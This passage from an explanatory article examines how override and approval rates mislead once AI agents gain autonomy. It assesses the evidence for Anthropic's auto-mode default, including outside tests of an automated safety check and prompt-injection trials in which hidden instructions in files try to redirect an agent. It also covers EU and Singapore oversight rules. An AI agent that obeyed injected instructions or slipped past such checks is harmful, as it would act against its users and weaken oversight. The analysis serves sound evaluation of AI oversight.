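Random assignment doesn't remove chance variation. With the sample sizes in the table, the margin of error is about 2.2 points for the 1-point difference on easy tasks and nearly 10 points for the 5-point difference on hard tasks. An 80% chance of detecting differences this size would require about 6,700 easy tasks and 1,250 hard ones per version, so a small team can realistically detect only large changes. It also has to check accepted outputs from both versions, because the new version's errors may be harder to notice.

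### Why the signal changes after promotion

An agent that no longer needs approval has no approval rate. The team can still count interruptions, complaints and later reversals, but those don't measure the same thing as the approval rate. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 2,000 replies wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the errors and override no correct replies, and customers complain about a quarter of the errors that reach them. The override rate is 3%. If the team removes review and the agent makes the same number of errors, the complaint rate is 1.25%, although customers now receive 100 wrong replies instead of 40.

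| Per 2,000 replies | With approval | Without approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors that reviewers stop | 60 | 0 |
| Errors that reach customers | 40 | 100 |
| Complaints | 10 | 25 |
| Rate a manager would probably watch | 3% overridden | 1.25% complained about |

If the manager plots both rates on one chart, the line falls from 3% to 1.25% when the agent is promoted, even though 2.5 times as many errors now reach customers.

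Weber and Taneja's framework uses the correction rate to demote autonomous agents as well as supervised ones. With a 5% limit, if reviewers catch 60% of a supervised agent's errors, it loses its tier once its error rate passes about 8%. If only a quarter of its errors lead to a correction after promotion, it keeps its new tier until its error rate passes 20%. The framework's automatic scorer and checks for unfamiliar requests might detect the decline earlier, but the limit on corrections should still be lower for autonomous agents.

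Comparing complaints before and after promotion is fairer, but complaints should rise even if the agent is no worse, because reviewers no longer stop any errors. If reviewers used to catch a share *d* of errors, the number reaching customers rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *d*), which is 2.5 if they caught 60% and 1.16 if they caught 13.6%. If complaints hardly change, the reviewers probably weren't stopping much, provided the tasks have stayed the same and customers have had time to complain.

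After expanding an agent's autonomy, a team can keep measuring correction, edit and override rates by still sending a random 5% of outputs for approval. At 1,000 outputs a week, it would have 300 reviewed items after six weeks. This works for email replies, which can wait an hour. For a coding agent that runs overnight, checking a random sample of finished work is more practical, because a single approval request could stop the work until morning.

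The team can also expand the agent's autonomy for a random half of users and keep approval prompts for the other half. The team can then compare complaints, reversals and incidents in the two groups over the same weeks to measure how much harm the approval step was preventing.

### Claude Code's change of default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on its individual and team plans a week later.

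The argument for the change started from the 97% approval rate on permission prompts, which Anthropic took as a sign that users were approving out of habit. A rule like Weber and Taneja's would have counted the same figure in the agent's favour. Both interpretations support fewer prompts, but the approval rate can't show that fewer prompts are safe, so the case for the change had to rest on other evidence.

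The change gave the checking to software, so the main question was whether the software stops more harm than people do. Only the experiment with 1,053 testers and the comparison of flagged sessions address that directly. Anthropic also commissioned tests of the software alone.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic had strengthened the check, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The test also can't show whether the check is better than a person, because no people reviewed the same attacks.

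Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if the attempts were independent, and about 4% if all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way. Even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Most of the protection therefore came from the models, so the test could show little about what auto mode added.

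Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That standard is easy to meet if users are inattentive. The experiment also did not include a group that saw only a few well-explained prompts for risky commands, and such a design might do better than either option.

The check's mistakes may also be more uniform than people's, because software that misses a certain type of command will probably miss it on every user's computer. Testers refused only about 5% of the commands that got past the check, but if 100 users each saw such a command, there would be a better than 99% chance that at least one would refuse it. The company could then discover the problem by studying refusals. Most users would still have approved the command, so this supports keeping some human review but not relying on it.

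Some of the supporting figures have the same weakness as an override rate. At Gusto, a payroll company, the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that it is useful without slowing people down. But the figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were justified. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but those users chose the mode and may already have been more productive.

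The evidence for the October expansion is weaker. Anthropic notes that the published data are specific to Claude Code, although it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. Managing email in a Claude app differs from coding and can go wrong in different ways. A rule that grants autonomy skill by skill would require separate evidence for such tasks.

The change has a good defence, though. Auto mode suspends the broadest standing rules that many users had written to avoid prompts, such as one allowing any Python command, so those commands now go through a check they used to skip. Users who had chosen another default could keep it.

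The announcement doesn't mention keeping a randomly chosen group on manual approval. Such a group would have made it much easier to discover whether the change was a mistake for some kinds of work.

### What official texts ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse the output, and stop the system. It doesn't require anyone to measure an override rate or a detection rate. The awareness requirement is modest, given that Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

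These obligations don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the obligations for them were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. An agent that ranks job applicants would fall into these categories, but an ordinary coding assistant or support bot usually would not.

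For most systems already in use on those dates, the obligations apply only after a significant change in design. Removing an approval step could arguably count as one. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives more specific guidance in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It advises organisations to track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It also recommends tracking response times and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. A low rate therefore counts towards promotion in Weber and Taneja's framework but may be a warning in IMDA's. The two positions are compatible if the team knows the detection rate, but IMDA doesn't specify what rate is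 too low.

MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, links automation bias to a system's past reliability. If that is right, people may have checked the last 300 items before an agent gets more autonomy less than any earlier ones.

In May 2026, Singapore also convened an international group of researchers, companies and government institutes. The group endorsed earned autonomy, in which organisations relax approval requirements when an agent has demonstrated its reliability instead of setting a fixed level in advance. It also observed that rules for granting and adjusting autonomy lag behind practice. It did not specify how much evidence is enough, so each organisation has to choose its own sample sizes and limits.

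IMDA suggests widening a release gradually, starting with experienced users, a few trusted tools and low-risk internal systems. It treats a change in an agent's autonomy as a material change that may need a full governance review, and it advises keeping human approval for irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions.

One of its examples is GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services. In October 2025, GovTech gave its own employees two coding assistants to use on low-risk systems, without connections to outside tools. In the next phase, developers at other agencies get the assistants, followed by outside contractors, while GovTech's own developers get the new tool connections first. If overrides rise after a step like this, the agency can more easily tell whether the new users or the new tools are responsible.
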